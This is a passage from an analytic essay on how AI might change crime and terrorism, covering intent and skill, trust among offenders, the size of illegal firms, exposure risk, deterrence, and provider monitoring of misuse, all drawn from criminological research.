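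If Gambetta and Hertog are right, these groups acquired many engineers without particularly needing their skills. Gambetta and Hertog doubt that the engineers made the groups more destructive, because the IRA and the Tamil Tigers carried out devastating attacks with mostly poorly educated members. But those were conventional attacks that needed little expertise, so we can learn little from the comparison about weapons that need more.

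### When the willing and the able are different people

Even among engineers, only a tiny fraction are militants. Most people who want to do harm lack the skills for it, so easier access to expertise matters most when it reaches someone who already has the intent.

In a hypothetical country of 50 million adults, 50 people would commit mass murder with a difficult weapon if they could, and one adult in 1,000 has the skill it requires. If skill and willingness are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.05. If willing people are 3.5 times as likely as others to have the skill, the expected number is still only about 0.18. But if software gave the skill to one in ten of the willing, five people would have both. Giving the same skill to everyone else would make no difference to this kind of harm.

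Long training probably reduces the overlap between people who are able to cause harm and people who want to. It takes years, during which people can change their minds or make a colleague suspicious, and it usually leads to a career they would not want to lose. Someone who gets expertise from AI goes through none of this. This is an inference, because no study has compared the intentions of people who learned from AI with those of people who trained conventionally.

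The five people in the example would still need materials, money and perhaps help. Aum Shinrikyo had willing, scientifically trained members, but its biological programme failed.

### Rare intent and very large harms

A common reply is that the risk can be serious even if few people want to attack, because one success could be catastrophic. Suppose someone attempts an attack once every ten years, and each attempt has a 1% chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, even though most decades would pass without a death. If AI raised the chance of success to 5%, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths a year, even if no more people wanted to attack.

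The arithmetic is correct, so the disagreement is about the numbers that go into it, which history doesn't settle. Even if there had been no attempts for 30 years, the true rate could be as high as one every ten years (at the usual 95% confidence level). Rare intent is therefore a reason to expect few attacks, but not to ignore what AI could add to the worst one. The reply is weaker for ordinary fraud, because willing offenders are plentiful and no single success is a catastrophe.

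The worst attacks may depend on organisation as well as individual skill. Helfstein and Wright (2011), in *Success, Lethality, and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda*, found that the looser movement inspired by al-Qaeda succeeded more often than the group's core, but the core caused more casualties. An individual who wants to do as much damage as the core would have to find partners or a substitute for them.

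### Finding partners without courts

Criminals can't sue a partner who keeps the money. They also can't advertise freely, and the RCMP's *A matter of mistrust* notes that information about reputations spreads poorly among them and is often unreliable. Diego Gambetta's *Codes of the underworld* (2009) examines how they work together anyway. In an interview excerpted by The Society Pages, Gambetta describes one solution, in which offenders show they can be trusted by telling a partner about bad things they have done, which gives the partner the power to expose them.

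Lusthaus (2012), in *Trust in the World of Cybercrime*, points out that cybercriminals collaborate widely, though one might expect them to work alone because online they deal with strangers whose names they don't know and whom they can't easily threaten. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, explains how they manage to collaborate, drawing on court documents, forum archives and interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former offenders in 20 countries.

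Offenders preferred people they had worked with before. One malware seller reasoned that a partner who expected more deals had no reason to run off after the first. When offenders needed someone new, they asked people they already trusted for recommendations. Neither method worked well among thousands of strangers, so forums added customer reviews, ratings and sections for naming cheats. More exclusive forums often required two members to vouch for a newcomer, and some punished those members if the newcomer misbehaved.

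These arrangements reduced cheating but did not end it. A former spammer told Lusthaus that legitimate companies had cheated him more often than criminals had. Another offender said that people in the business of stealing should expect to be robbed.

Trust also proved easy to damage. In the mid-2000s an FBI agent became an administrator of DarkMarket, then perhaps the leading English-language forum for cybercrime. Arrests followed, but Lusthaus thinks the operation had a larger effect on people who were not arrested. Many experienced offenders left the big forums for small circles of people they knew. Some now meet their partners in person, so they can identify them and, if necessary, threaten them.

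AI does little to solve this problem directly. It can write a contract but can't enforce it. It might make trust scarcer, because forums rely on written reviews and software can produce fake ones at almost no cost.

### Why illegal businesses stay small

The economist Peter Reuter studied illegal gambling and moneylending in New York in the mid-1970s. He found many small, short-lived businesses rather than the Mafia control of popular belief. One attempt to fix prices among bookmakers failed because the organisers couldn't identify all their competitors.

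In *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (National Institute of Justice, 1985), Reuter explains why illegality tends to keep businesses small. Each extra employee adds risk as well as cost, because employees know a great deal about the owner's crimes and the police offer leniency to people who inform on someone more important. Owners can secure loyalty with higher wages, threats or by hiring relatives, but wages and threats are expensive and few owners have dozens of suitable relatives.

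Illegal firms also struggle to get outside investment. A lender can't check audited accounts or go to court to recover a debt, and an auditor who worked for several such firms would know enough to ruin them all.

Reliable staff seem to have been scarce too. An undercover policeman who rose quickly in an illegal lottery said that simply turning up on time had made him an outstanding employee.

Reuter argues that illegal firms will be smaller than they would be if legal, so some can still be large. Scam compounds employ hundreds of people, but they operate where the police are weak or complicit, and their guards stop workers from leaving. An employee's knowledge is much less dangerous to an owner in those conditions.

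### Ten people or two

Each extra participant makes a plan more likely to be exposed. If each of n people independently has a chance p of exposing it, whether by informing, boasting or making a mistake, the chance that it stays hidden is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, a plan involving two people has about a 90% chance of staying hidden (0.95²), and one involving ten people has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰).

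The 5% is invented, and the risks are not independent. Members of a group share the same leaders and habits, so some groups are careless throughout. Suppose that in half of all groups each member has a 10% chance of exposing the plan, and that in the other half nobody does. The average risk per member is still 5%, but a group of ten would now stay hidden about 67% of the time. Other factors make large groups more likely to be exposed. The first two members may be old friends, while the tenth is more likely to be a stranger, a poor fit or an informant.

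Other people expose many plots. Of the foiled jihadist plots in START's 2017 brief, 29% were foiled mainly because of informants and another 17% because of tips from the community or family. Surveillance was the largest single category, at 36%.

Yet larger groups don't always do worse. In START's 2016 data, half of the plots with one participant succeeded at least partly, compared with 61% of those with two or three and 73% of those with four or more. In the 2017 brief, by contrast, 63% of definite or possible "lone wolves" had some success, compared with about a fifth of all the jihadist plots.

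Part of this conflict probably comes from how the researchers define acting alone. The 2017 brief excludes anyone who met people they believed were like-minded, and that would include people who met an undercover officer posing as a sympathiser. Many of the loners whom the police caught would therefore not count as lone wolves, and the success rate of the rest would look higher. The exclusion could remove many cases, since Knefel reports on a study led by John Horgan in which 22 of 39 convicted "lone actors" had been in contact with an informant or undercover officer.

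The 2016 result also concerns success rather than secrecy, and a plot can stay secret but fail because one person can't do all the work. The calculation above covers only the risk that accomplices add. They also bring labour and skill, and in the plots behind the 2016 result that help may have outweighed the risk.

### Likely punishment and severe punishment

In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence for the deterrent effect of certain punishment, especially the chance of being caught, than for that of longer sentences. In Becker's model, an offender who is indifferent to risk would regard a 10% chance of two years in prison and a 5% chance of four years as equally bad. Research suggests that real offenders don't, possibly because people rarely know what sentence they would get and give little weight to the distant years of a long one.

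If that holds for crimes committed with AI, longer sentences for using it would probably deter few people. A change in the chance of arrest would matter more, and AI could raise or lower that chance. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, but investigators can use it as well. For a hacker in a country that won't extradite them, the chance of punishment may already be close to zero, so doubling the sentence would have almost no effect.

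The threat of prison also does not deter someone who expects to die in an attack. The likelihood of failing may still deter them, and the police can still stop them. For the rarest and worst harms, detection probably matters more for stopping attacks than for deterring attackers.

### Software in place of accomplices

Replacing accomplices with software leaves fewer people who might bargain with prosecutors, demand a share of the money or develop a guilty conscience. If software replaced eight of the ten people in the earlier example, the chance of staying hidden would rise from 60% to 90%. Using software would also ease the staffing problem that Reuter describes, though the lack of credit and enforceable contracts would remain.

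But the company that runs the software can also notice the plan and report it. OpenAI, for example, learned about a large Chinese influence operation because one person used ChatGPT to polish status reports. The two-person plan would lose its advantage over the ten-person plan if the company detected and reported about one such plan in three (0.9 × 0.66 ≈ 0.6). This risk doesn't apply to downloadable models.

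This monitoring is difficult because few users intend serious violence, which worsens the false-alarm problem that Anthropic's nuclear classifier faces. If 10 of a provider's 10 million users were planning serious violence, a system that caught a third of them and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would flag about three plotters and 1,000 innocent people. Human reviewers could probably narrow that down, but only by reading many private conversations. By contrast, an accomplice who goes to the police usually knows who is planning what.

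Models can also refuse to help, as people do. People differ in what they will refuse, so someone recruiting ten accomplices runs the risk that any one of them will say no. Copies of one model behave much more alike, so a working safeguard protects against many users at once, but a flaw in it may let many of them through.

So far there is little evidence of AI replacing people in the later stages of fraud. *All the Pieces Matter!* (November 2026), a study of a fraud forum, found only 8 AI-related events, out of more than 1,000, in the stages where offenders carry out a fraud and extract the money, although AI came up routinely in discussions of tools and capabilities. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to practice, but the finding fits the fact that offenders often need a person at these stages to hold an account or take a risk.

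Partners provide company as well as labour. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to hacking value the social connections and sense of identity as much as the knowledge. Someone who learns alone from a chatbot might lose interest sooner than someone who joins a forum, or might never meet the friends who would have drawn them further into crime. But they would also have fewer people to notice what they were doing or talk them out of it. No study has yet measured which effect is larger.
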